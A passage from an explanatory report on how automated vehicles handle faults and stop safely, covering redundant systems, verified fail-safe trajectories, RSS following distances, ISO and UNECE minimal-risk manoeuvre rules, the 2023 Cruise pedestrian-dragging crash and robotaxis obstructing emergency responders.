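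The separate power supplies matter as much as the second set of parts, because two braking systems that share one battery both stop working when it fails.

As an invented example, suppose the main brakes fail once in 10,000 hours of driving and the backup fails just as often, independently. If the car stops within 19 seconds of losing its main brakes, the backup will also fail before it has stopped about once in 19 billion hours. If the car instead drives on for five hours to finish its shift, that becomes once in 20 million hours. Failures with a shared cause, such as a software error, can matter far more than independent ones. If just 1% of main-brake failures also disable the backup, the car loses both about once in a million hours.

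The calculation also assumes that the backup was working when the main brakes failed. A backup that switches on only in an emergency might have broken months earlier. Waymo kept its second computer running all the time, and the system ran thousands of fault checks every second.

The backup must also take over before a fault can lead to a hazardous event. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time in which that could happen if no safety mechanism acted. Detecting the fault and switching to the backup must together take less time than this interval.

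The interval depends on the fault and on what the car is doing. Suppose a steering fault starts to pull a car sideways at 1 m/s², and the car has 65 centimetres to spare on each side. If the backup steering can push back equally hard, it must start within 0.8 seconds to keep the car in its lane. If the fault pulls at 4 m/s² and the backup can match it, the limit is 0.4 seconds. A brake failure on an empty road may leave much more time, but at 108 km/h behind a braking car, every tenth of a second of delay uses up three metres.

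In 2020, Waymo's second computer only had to bring the car to a safe stop. Such a backup can manage with fewer sensors because it needs to stay in its lane and avoid whatever is ahead, but does not need to overtake or turn across traffic. However, the distance it can see limits how fast the car can safely travel. With a view of 60 metres, a half-second response and braking of 4 m/s², a car can stop for a stationary obstacle from 72 km/h. From 108 km/h, it would hit the obstacle at 84 km/h. Even if the car is already braking when the backup takes over, it needs about two seconds to slow from 108 km/h to a speed at which 60 metres is enough. During that time, it depends on what the main computer detected before it failed.

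Waymo has since changed its design. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the current computer to two independent engines that normally work as one unit, with either able to take over if the other develops a fault. This brings the computing closer to fail-operational, but a car that has lost one half no longer has a backup. The longer it keeps driving, the greater the risk described in the five-hour shift example.

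### Planning the way out in advance

Working brakes do not help a car that has driven into a position where no manoeuvre can avoid a crash. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out a method that keeps the car out of such positions. It repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The ordinary planner proposes an intended path, assuming that other road users will do what is most likely.
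2. A prediction program calculates every place that each road user could lawfully occupy at each moment over the next few seconds.
3. A verification program finds the last point on the intended path from which the car can still escape without entering any of those places.
4. From that point it plans a branch, called a fail-safe trajectory, that leads to a safe state. It tries braking first, and if braking is not enough it tries swerving into the next lane.
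5. If the program can verify both the first part of the intended path and the branch, the car drives on. If not, the car keeps to the last path that passed, including its branch.

The safe state can be a standstill in a suitable place, or a position behind another vehicle with enough room to brake or swerve if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. Swerving often needs less room than braking. Under the limits Pek and Althoff set for their tests, a car at 50 km/h needs 28 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle but only 17 metres to move over one lane, provided that lane is free.

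The proof that the car always has an escape is by induction. The car begins at a standstill and stays there until it has verified a path that includes an escape. In each later cycle, it either verifies a new path of this kind and switches to it, or continues on the old one, so it never has to plan an escape during an emergency.

Pek and Althoff start the branch as late as possible, because designers usually want a safety system to intervene only when it must. In most cycles the car never reaches the branch, because newer measurements rule out some of the movements the program had allowed for, and a new branch replaces the old one. If the car starts on a branch and the danger passes, it can return to normal driving once it verifies a new path.

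The program predicts only a few seconds ahead because the range of positions each car could reach grows quickly. A car travelling at 54 km/h that can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² could be anywhere along a five-metre stretch after one second, and anywhere along a 45-metre stretch after three. If the program predicted much further ahead, the possible positions of a few cars would cover the whole road, and it would reject every path.

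Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, also use the branch to protect against computer failure. The car stores its last verified branch in a separate, redundant memory. The car's controller can still follow the stored branch if the computer fails, even if the failure includes the part that does the verifying. Pek and colleagues conclude that the safety layer does not need a second computer of its own.

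A car can follow a stored stopping path only if its controller, brakes, steering and motion sensing still work, and while replaying the path it cannot react to an obstacle that its sensors had missed. The stored path may also be too short. Pek and colleagues planned four or five seconds ahead, but a car braking from 108 km/h at 4 m/s² takes seven and a half seconds to stop. After five seconds it would still be travelling at 36 km/h, so it would also need stored instructions for the rest of the stop.

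### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at up to 54 km/h. The obstacles were foam dummies or vehicles that existed only in the car's software. The car avoided a collision every time. They describe three cases in detail:

- They gave the car a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. The safety layer let it accelerate to about 36 km/h, then took the branch and stopped just short of the dummy.
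- A simulated car about 45 metres ahead cut in and braked hard. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder. It could start this swerve a quarter of a second later than it could have started braking.
- A pedestrian, represented by a foam dummy with simulated movement, stepped into the lane at 1.5 m/s. The BMW swerved into the next lane, passed the pedestrian and then stopped.

Verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds in these cases, on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz. Pek and Althoff say the whole calculation takes under 40 milliseconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels less than 1.2 metres. In earlier computer tests, Pek and colleagues needed 16 milliseconds on a highway and 14 in a city.

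The experiments show that a computer can plan the branches quickly enough and that a real car can drive them, but they give little indication of how often the safety layer would interfere in ordinary traffic. To find out, Pek and Althoff recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and afterwards checked the driver's actions as if a planner had proposed them. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. Based on their percentages, the failures break down as follows.

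| | Reason the check failed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Justified | The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 |
| Justified | A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Unjustified | The program did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 |
| Unjustified | The software failed to find a branch that existed | 14 |
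| Unjustified | A vehicle had driven off the edge of the map | 7 |

The 54 unjustified failures lasted about 12 seconds in total during a 23-minute trip. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%, which is tolerable for a passenger but a nuisance to a driver close behind. Engineers can fix most of these failures by adding right-of-way rules to the program. The 26 failures caused by following too closely are harder to remove because they arise from the way people normally drive.

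### How much distance to leave

A car that follows too closely may be unable to stop safely if the car ahead brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye calculated the necessary gap as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas that a computer can check.

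For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS assumes a bad case. The front car brakes hard. The rear car speeds up during its response time, then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- *d*: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- *v* and *u*: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
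- *ρ*: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- *b*: the least it will brake afterwards
- *B*: the hardest the front car will brake

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

| | Response of 0.5 s | Response of 1.15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed during the response | 15 m | 34.5 m |
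| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 120.1 m | 130.4 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 79 m | 110 m |

The slower response adds 31 metres. About 20 metres of this comes from travelling for longer before braking, and most of the rest comes from starting to brake at a higher speed.

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, and it then requires a "proper response". Once the response time has passed, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped until the situation is no longer dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. When there are several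 cars around it, the car calculates its response to each and applies the strictest limit.

The assumed braking rates affect the gap at least as much as the response time does. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time from the 79-metre example.

| Change | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 39 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Rear car can manage only 3 m/s² | 119 m |
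| Front car could stop instantly | 135 m |

The third row also applies to backup brakes. If the main brakes guarantee 4 m/s² but the backup guarantees only 3 m/s², a car following at 79 metres is safe only while its main brakes work. To remain safe if the main brakes fail just as the car ahead makes an emergency stop, it must always stay 119 metres back or have a stronger backup.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other people's common sense and for lacking a formal specification against which a car could verify its paths. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since addressed part of the second criticism by expressing the RSS rules for driving in line as a formal model and proving with theorem-proving software that the modelled cars do not collide. The proof does not cover sideways movement. RSS and Pek and Althoff's method also have more in common than the criticism suggests. In the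 first example, Pek and Althoff's safe-distance formula would require 71 metres instead of 79, solely because it does not allow for the rear car accelerating during its response.

### What the proofs assume

These proofs guarantee safety only while their assumptions hold. Pek and Althoff assume the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the prediction program reserves no space for that person, and the verification program can approve a path straight through them. Wider safety margins can allow for an error in an object's position, but not for an object the software missed. Waymo's independent collision-avoidance systems were useful in 2020 because they could slow or stop the car for something the main system had not detected.

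The second assumption is that other people obey the law. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) use the term "legal safety" for the resulting guarantee that the car never causes an accident, whatever others lawfully do. The prediction program initially excludes illegal manoeuvres, such as reversing in a lane or entering one meant for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks a rule, the program stops applying that rule when predicting their movements. This helps if a car has been on the wrong side of the road for several seconds, but not if it crosses the centre line a moment before impact.

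Some dangers remain however well the car drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy highway with others in front, behind and on both sides. No action it takes can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

The assumption about traffic behind is the most troubling one for a vehicle whose fallback is to stop. When Pek and Althoff's program plans a stop in the current lane, it ignores the vehicles behind because the law requires them to keep a safe distance, though many drivers don't. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, 45 metres apart, and the rear driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 12 metres, but at 8 m/s² the rear car hits it at about 50 km/h. Both stops count as legally safe, and the rear driver would be to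 blame for the crash. To avoid the crash as well as the blame, an ADS has to take the following car into account when choosing how hard to brake. Starting to brake before the last possible moment also helps, because a late start rules out gentle braking.

### Caution and hesitation

Stricter assumptions cover more emergencies but make the car harder for other drivers to share the road with. At 108 km/h, a gap of 79 metres is 2.6 seconds, while the common two-second rule gives 60 metres. In heavy traffic, other drivers will move into the larger gap, and each time the car has to brake to open another one.

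Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overly defensive car would confuse human drivers and block traffic, for example if it changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust. If it had to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the values for such assumptions, since these determine what every driver may reasonably expect of others. The values would also have to vary with the road surface, because a braking rate that is achievable on dry asphalt may be impossible on ice.

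Althoff is more confident about performance. In the Technical University of Munich's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, he says simulations showed that the safety layer did not reduce driving performance. The recorded trip near Munich is better evidence because it includes real drivers and an imperfect map, and on that trip the layer did briefly interfere without good reason.

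Slowing down earlier and more gently helps keep a safe stop available. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) criticises RSS for treating the driver's response as either no reaction or emergency braking, which ignores that careful drivers ease off early. In the study's comparison, easing off early greatly reduced the number of situations where a crash was unavoidable. A planner that did the same would need its emergency branch less often.

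Researchers are also trying to make the predictions less pessimistic. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes that the vehicle learn the range of other vehicles' possible movements as it drives, instead of always assuming the widest range. The narrower range depends on other drivers continuing to behave as they have so far, and a driver who has been steady for ten minutes can still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

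### Checking a learned driver

Separating the planner from the safety layer has become more important as companies let neural networks choose the car's path. Such a network has no readable rules to check, but a separate program can check each path it proposes. Pek and colleagues designed their safety layer for this purpose. It sits between the planner and the controller and takes only the proposed paths and a list of detected obstacles as input, so developers can retrain the planner without having to certify it. Prototypes of the layer's components had only a few thousand lines of code, so it is realistic to check the code formally.

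The BMW test with the deliberately bad planner is good evidence for this approach, because the safety layer prevented a crash without relying on the planner. Such a layer would also have rejected the *Fail2Drive* model's plan to drive at full speed towards a vehicle it had detected, provided the layer received the same detection. It could not prevent a collision with a wall that the perception software had misclassified as open road.

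Waymo uses a similar division. According to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a generative AI model generates possible driving paths and a separate onboard validation layer verifies them. Waymo (2026) says this layer monitors every proposed path and is non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. The company contrasts this design with pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands and the reasons for those commands are hard to trace. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, makes the same case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because some of its competitors rely on single end-to-end systems.

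Unlike Pek and Althoff's, Waymo's validation layer is itself based on AI. Pek and Althoff ruled out machine learning for planning the emergency branch because that part must always finish on time and be open to audit. A learned checker may cope better with untidy traffic that fixed rules would reject, but it does not come with a proof like theirs. Its value depends on how often it fails in the same situations as the planner it checks. Two networks trained on similar data may well fail in the same situations, and only testing can reveal how often they do.

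Other designs keep the checker rule-based. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield that compares an AI system's proposed action with rules such as keeping a safe distance. The shield uses model checking, a technique that checks whether any state the system could reach would break a rule. If the action breaks one, the shield either changes it to a safe alternative or blocks it. Blocking is enough when the AI proposes to pull out of a parking space, because the car can stay where it is. At 108 km/h the car keeps moving after an action is blocked, so the shield needs a safe alternative ready before it blocks anything.

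## Choosing where and how to stop

A verified path to a standstill keeps a car from hitting anything on the way, but it does not determine where the car should stop. A car that loses a sensor on a motorway could stop in its lane, cross to the hard shoulder or drive slowly to the next exit. The places furthest from traffic are usually the safest to wait in, but reaching them takes more time and more working equipment.

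### From a straight stop to finishing the trip

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), classifies the minimal-risk manoeuvres of cars and other light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest types. An early outline of the project, published by BSI, listed five types. In type 1, the straight stop, the system brakes without steering. In type 2, the in-lane stop, it also steers to keep the car within its lane. A separate Part 2 covers type 3, the road-shoulder stop. ISO registered Part 2 as a project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still cite it as a draft in 2026.

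The table adds three options: stopping in a slower lane, driving to an exit or parking place, and finishing the trip.

| Where the trip ends | Sensors needed | Steering needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | None to carry it out, though forward sensors help to avoid obstacles | None | 9 seconds from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² |
| In the current lane | Lane position and the road ahead | Enough to follow the lane | The same |
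| In a slower lane | Front, side and rear | Full | About 4 more seconds for each lane |
| On the hard shoulder | Front, side and rear, with a view of the shoulder | Full | The same, if there is a shoulder |
| At the next exit or parking place | Enough to drive in traffic, perhaps slowly | Full | Minutes: 5 km at 60 km/h takes five |
| At the destination | Enough for the whole route, under tighter limits | Full | The rest of the trip |

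Stopping in a straight line is a poor choice at high speed because roads bend. On a motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car braking in a straight line from 130 km/h would take 163 metres to stop and end up 13 metres to one side of its lane. From 50 km/h, it would take 24 metres and drift about 30 centimetres.

ISO's standard includes principles for deciding which type of manoeuvre a vehicle can perform in a given situation. The contents list of the final draft also includes a clause on changing the type partway through. For example, a car heading for the shoulder may find a broken-down van there and have to stop in its lane instead. The standard does not cover the decision to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

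Sometimes a vehicle can stop only in its lane. For example, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes a car that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and drains its backup battery before it can reach the side of the road. Other examples include a broken axle, redundant sensors that give conflicting readings, a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once, and a flooded road. The consortium therefore wants every vehicle to be able to make a controlled stop in its lane at any point in the trip, even while it is trying to reach a better place to stop. A car that can travel at 120 km/h should always reserve enough power to brake to a halt from that speed, and should be able to stay stationary without power.

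### Changing lanes during the manoeuvre

For motorway systems, UNECE's list of possible stopping places ("target stop areas") includes the emergency lane, the hard shoulder, other road surface beside the carriageway, the slowest lane of traffic and the car's own lane. UNECE allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, so makers of faster systems cannot rely on in-lane stops alone.

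The system may change lanes only if doing so reduces the risk to occupants and other road users. It needs working sensors to the front, side and rear, enough free space, and no failure that limits its ability to change lanes safely. It normally has to wait three seconds after the stopping manoeuvre begins before changing lanes. It may change lanes sooner if the shoulder is about to end, if a failure makes waiting impractical, or if the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. The indicator replaces the hazard lights during the lane change, and the hazard lights come back on afterwards. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop on the lane marking.

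UNECE also limits how much the lane change may disturb a vehicle coming up from behind. In an ordinary lane change, that vehicle should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap should never fall below the distance the automated car travels in one second. During a minimal-risk manoeuvre the limits are looser, at 3.7 m/s² and, for a move towards slower traffic or the shoulder, half a second. If the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line, the clear distance needed behind the car is

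*D* = 0.4*w* + *w*²/(2 × 3.7) + 0.5*v*

where *v* is the automated car's speed and *w* is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling, both in metres per second. If the sensors detect nobody, the system must assume that a vehicle is just beyond their range and travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, this gives the following distances for a move into a slower lane, if the automated car holds its speed.

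| Speed of the automated car | Clear distance needed behind it |
|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 38 m |
| 80 km/h | 87 m |
| 40 km/h | 169 m |

Braking early can therefore leave the car unable to change lanes. With rear sensors that reach 100 metres, it could move over at 80 km/h but not at 40 km/h. Moving onto the shoulder requires less distance behind the car, because UNECE has the system assume that a vehicle there is travelling at no more than 80 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car would need only 27 metres.

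Lane changes also take time. UNECE says systems should aim for no more than 1 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration, and at that rate a car needs at least 3.7 seconds to move across by 3.5 metres. A car in the middle lane of three must do this twice to reach the shoulder. With the three-second wait, that takes about ten and a half seconds, or 233 metres at a steady 80 km/h, followed by another 62 metres of braking. The car's steering, side sensors and rear sensors must all keep working for that long.

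### Ranking the stops a car can still reach

An ADS with several possible stops needs to rank them. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues argue in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2021) for hierarchies of minimal-risk conditions, because a system can degrade in many ways. Bryant Walker Smith made a similar proposal years before his 2022 article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

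Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, used such a hierarchy in its cars. It appears in an investigation that Cruise (2024) released after a serious collision. The investigation includes separate reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent.

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | At the end of its shift |
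| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | At the depot, after finishing its trip under tighter limits if necessary |
| 3 | Reduced performance that puts safe driving at risk | In a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system, with the backup in use | In a safe place away from junctions and similar hazards, after slowing gradually |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | In its lane, after slowing quickly |

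The hierarchy ranks cars by how well they can still drive, but the risk of a stop also depends on the road. Kröger and Brettin point out that people do not usually consider it safe to stop in a motorway lane, because the other traffic is fast. Traffic on urban and rural roads is slower, and drivers there are more used to stationary vehicles. Even a hard shoulder may carry more risk than society accepts, and a place that was safe when the car stopped may become dangerous as traffic changes.

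Kröger and Brettin also report Gyllenhammar and colleagues' argument about when a minimal-risk condition is acceptable. It depends on how often the vehicle performs such manoeuvres, how risky the stopping position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. A simple formula combines the three:

expected crashes = number of stops × (*m* + *rt*)

Here *m* is the probability of a crash on the way to the stopping place, *r* is the probability of a crash per minute while the car is stopped there, and *t* is the number of minutes until someone moves it or makes it safe.

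### Comparing the lane with the shoulder

Suppose that a stationary car has a crash probability of 0.002 a minute in a live motorway lane and 0.0001 a minute on the shoulder, and that help takes 20 minutes to arrive. All the probabilities in this comparison are invented. Waiting in the lane carries a risk of 0.002 × 20 = 0.04, and waiting on the shoulder a risk of 0.002. Pulling over is therefore better if the extra manoeuvre adds less than 0.038 to the probability of a crash. (Adding up the minutes slightly overstates the risk, but the error is small when the total is this low.)

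If all the sensors work and the extra manoeuvre adds a risk of 0.001, pulling over carries a total risk of 0.003, less than a tenth of the risk of staying in the lane. The advantage is smaller if help is close. If someone could move the car within two minutes, pulling over would be safer only if the extra manoeuvre added less than 0.0038.

Now suppose that the sensors on the shoulder side have failed and the car must cross another lane without being able to check it. If there is a 10% chance that a vehicle is alongside, and half of those vehicles could not avoid a collision, crossing adds a risk of 0.05. This is more than the 0.04 risk of standing in the lane, so the car should stay where it is. Staying may still be safer in lighter traffic. With a tenth of the traffic, the chance that a vehicle is alongside may fall to 1%, so that crossing adds only 0.005, but the risk of standing in the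 lane may also fall, to 0.004. UNECE's rule leads to the same choice, since it does not let a system start a lane change when a failure makes the change unsafe.

A car cannot pull over in a tunnel without a shoulder. Suppose that standing in the lane there carries a crash risk of 0.004 a minute, because approaching drivers have less room to steer round the car, and that the tunnel ends in one kilometre. At 40 km/h, the car could reach the shoulder beyond the tunnel in a minute and a half. If driving with the fault carries a crash risk of 0.01 a minute, driving on is much safer.

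| Situation (invented numbers, help takes 20 minutes) | Stop in the lane | Go further | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open motorway, sensors working | 0.040 | 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003 | Shoulder |
| Open motorway, side sensors failed | 0.040 | 0.050 + 0.002 = 0.052 | Lane |
| Tunnel, car can still drive slowly | 0.080 | 0.015 + 0.002 = 0.017 | Shoulder beyond the tunnel |
| Tunnel, car can barely detect the road ahead | 0.080 | 0.150 + 0.002 = 0.152 | Lane |

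In the last row, driving on carries a risk of 0.1 a minute. The two choices are equally risky when that risk is about 0.05, so the system has to estimate both how badly the fault affects its driving and how dangerous the tunnel is.

These figures are based on the assumption that all crashes are equally harmful. A truck that hits a stationary car at 90 km/h will usually do more damage than a car that brushes against another while changing lanes. If the crash into the stationary car did five times as much harm as the lane-change crash, the limit of 0.038 would rise to 0.19, and even crossing blind would be the better choice. A rule that allowed this would put other drivers at risk to protect the car's occupants, so a designer should not adopt it on the basis of expected harm alone.

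A fleet's crash risk also depends on how often its cars stop. At the same rate of 0.003 crashes per shoulder stop, a fleet that makes ten such stops per million miles can expect 0.03 crashes from them. A fleet that stops once per million miles, but in a live lane, can expect 0.04. If its operator halved the time that each car stood there, the figure would fall to 0.02, below that of the first fleet. This may satisfy a regulator who looks at fleet averages, but anyone in a car stopped in the lane would still face a much higher risk than someone stopped on a shoulder.

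Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with this problem before the trip. Designers could exclude a place from a vehicle's ODD if the only stop available there would be unacceptable, even though the vehicle can drive there normally. For the tunnel, this might mean that the car does not enter with any fault that could strand it inside. This would not help a car that developed its first fault halfway through.

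### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

All these comparisons hold only if the system has correctly identified what happened to the car. In San Francisco, a Cruise car misjudged a collision and then dragged a pedestrian along the road while performing a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

At about 9.29 pm, the Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane. A Nissan with a human driver was beside it. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side. The sequence below comes mainly from Exponent, with some details from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Times run from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

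| Time | What happened | What the Cruise system did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal | Tracked her, predicted that she would leave its lane in time and kept accelerating |
| −4.7 s | She stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but checked only for conflicts with its own path |
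| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking | Continued at 17.6 mph, expecting neither of them to enter its lane |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres in front of it | Tracked her only intermittently and did not brake |
| −0.25 s | The car was about to hit her | Detected that something occupied the space ahead, then began to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her | Recorded a collision with the side of the car |
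| 1.78 s | The car came to a stop | Concluded that it still had to pull over |
| 1.83 s | The car moved off with her underneath | Accelerated to as much as 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | Her body was resisting the car's movement | Detected a mismatch in wheel rotation and began another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stopped for good, having dragged her about six metres | Had still not recognised that there was a person under it |

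Exponent's investigators and Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, judge the first impact differently. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, since even drivers who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond. It concludes in its summary that the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid it either. But it also calculated that the car would have avoided all contact if it had requested braking the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. Koopman stresses that calculation and adds that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone on a crossing.

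The two accounts agree about what went wrong after the impact. Cruise's software selected its response to a collision by estimating how severe it was and which part of the car it involved. To locate the impact, it used the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software incorrectly inferred that she had been beside the car.

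If the software had recognised a frontal collision, it would have ordered an emergency stop. Because it mistook the collision for a side one, it ordered what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, which the company had designed to get cars out of active traffic. The car also failed to keep classifying her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this stage because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

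A map error then set the car moving again. The car had first stopped in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for the manoeuvre, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not treat the position as valid. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if either the collision diagnosis or the map had been correct.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the collision, so checks for broken parts could not have prevented the dragging. Cruise's hierarchy of degraded states helped to end it because the system mistook the effect of the pedestrian's body for a loss of driving ability. Her body held back the car, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). A left-side camera showed her feet and lower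 legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, so nobody had time to intervene.

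California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not mentioned the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. Koopman recommends reading both investigation reports as the account most favourable to Cruise, because the company commissioned them while it was trying to regain regulators' trust.

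Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *NHTSA Recall #23E086000* (2023). The remedy was a software update, which Cruise installed in its supervised test cars and promised to install in its driverless cars before they returned to service. Cruise said in a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International that the recall covered cases in which the collision software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". This wording suggests that an updated car could still pull over after some collisions, so the remedy would still depend on distinguishing those collisions from ones after which the car should stay where it is.

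### When to stay put after a collision

If the Cruise software kept the car stopped after a real side collision, the car would block a lane on a street with a 25 mph limit, but if it pulled away after a frontal collision with a person, it could drag or crush them. Because the second mistake is much worse, a system should move only when it has strong evidence that nobody is in the way, which a single estimate of where the impact occurred does not provide.

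Waiting for a remote assistant also adds little risk. Even at the invented motorway risk of 0.002 a minute, a one-minute wait in a live lane raises the probability of a crash by 0.002. If dragging someone does as much harm as an average crash, and the assistant would notice the person, moving off at once is better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 500. Nobody could reasonably assume the chance is that low after a car has hit an unidentified object that its software treats as a possible pedestrian.

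Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if it holds up traffic. He also wants the system to locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, before the car moves. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic, sometimes blocking emergency crews, encouraged designers to make cars clear the lane quickly. Exponent similarly concludes that an alert driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

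UNECE applies a human standard of this kind to motorway systems. The system must respond, for example by stopping, to any collision that a competent and careful driver could be expected to notice and that national traffic rules require a driver to respond to. On a motorway, a stationary car is in more danger and much less likely to have a pedestrian underneath, so moving sooner may be right. The system still needs to determine what the car has hit, and whether the steering and brakes still work, before it moves to the shoulder.

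## After the stop: clearing the road and getting moving again

A car that stops and waits obstructs other road users. The comparisons so far have covered only crashes, so they would not include an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late because a robotaxi has blocked the street. Someone also has to get the car moving again, but regulators have written far more about how a vehicle should stop than about what should happen next.

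### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

On 1 March 2026, a shooting in Austin, Texas, killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. According to Tandon and colleagues, a driverless car stopped in the roadway near the scene and obstructed an ambulance, and first responders had to steer the car out of the way. The car hit nobody, so the fallback may have succeeded if judged only by whether it lowered the risk of a crash.

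Tandon and colleagues list 11 publicly reported incidents or complaints from 2022 to 2026 and sort them by the part of the driving system that fell short. Seven are in just two categories.

| Part that fell short | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: recognising what is going on | 5 | A car drove away from police officers during a stop |
| Planning: deciding what to do | 6 | Several cars pulled over in severe weather in Austin and partly blocked a ramp |
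| Control: carrying it out | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped together in narrow San Francisco streets and could not clear the road |

The list shows several ways stopping can do harm, but not how often it does. Its entries come from news reports, a court case, city complaints and a legislative hearing, which supplied five of them, and stops that caused no trouble go unreported. One entry concerns a delivery robot, and a few describe vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still. Tandon and colleagues also had to guess which heading each incident belonged under, because they did not have the vehicles' logs. They attributed the Cruise dragging to perception and control, for example, whereas Cruise's investigators also found a map error.

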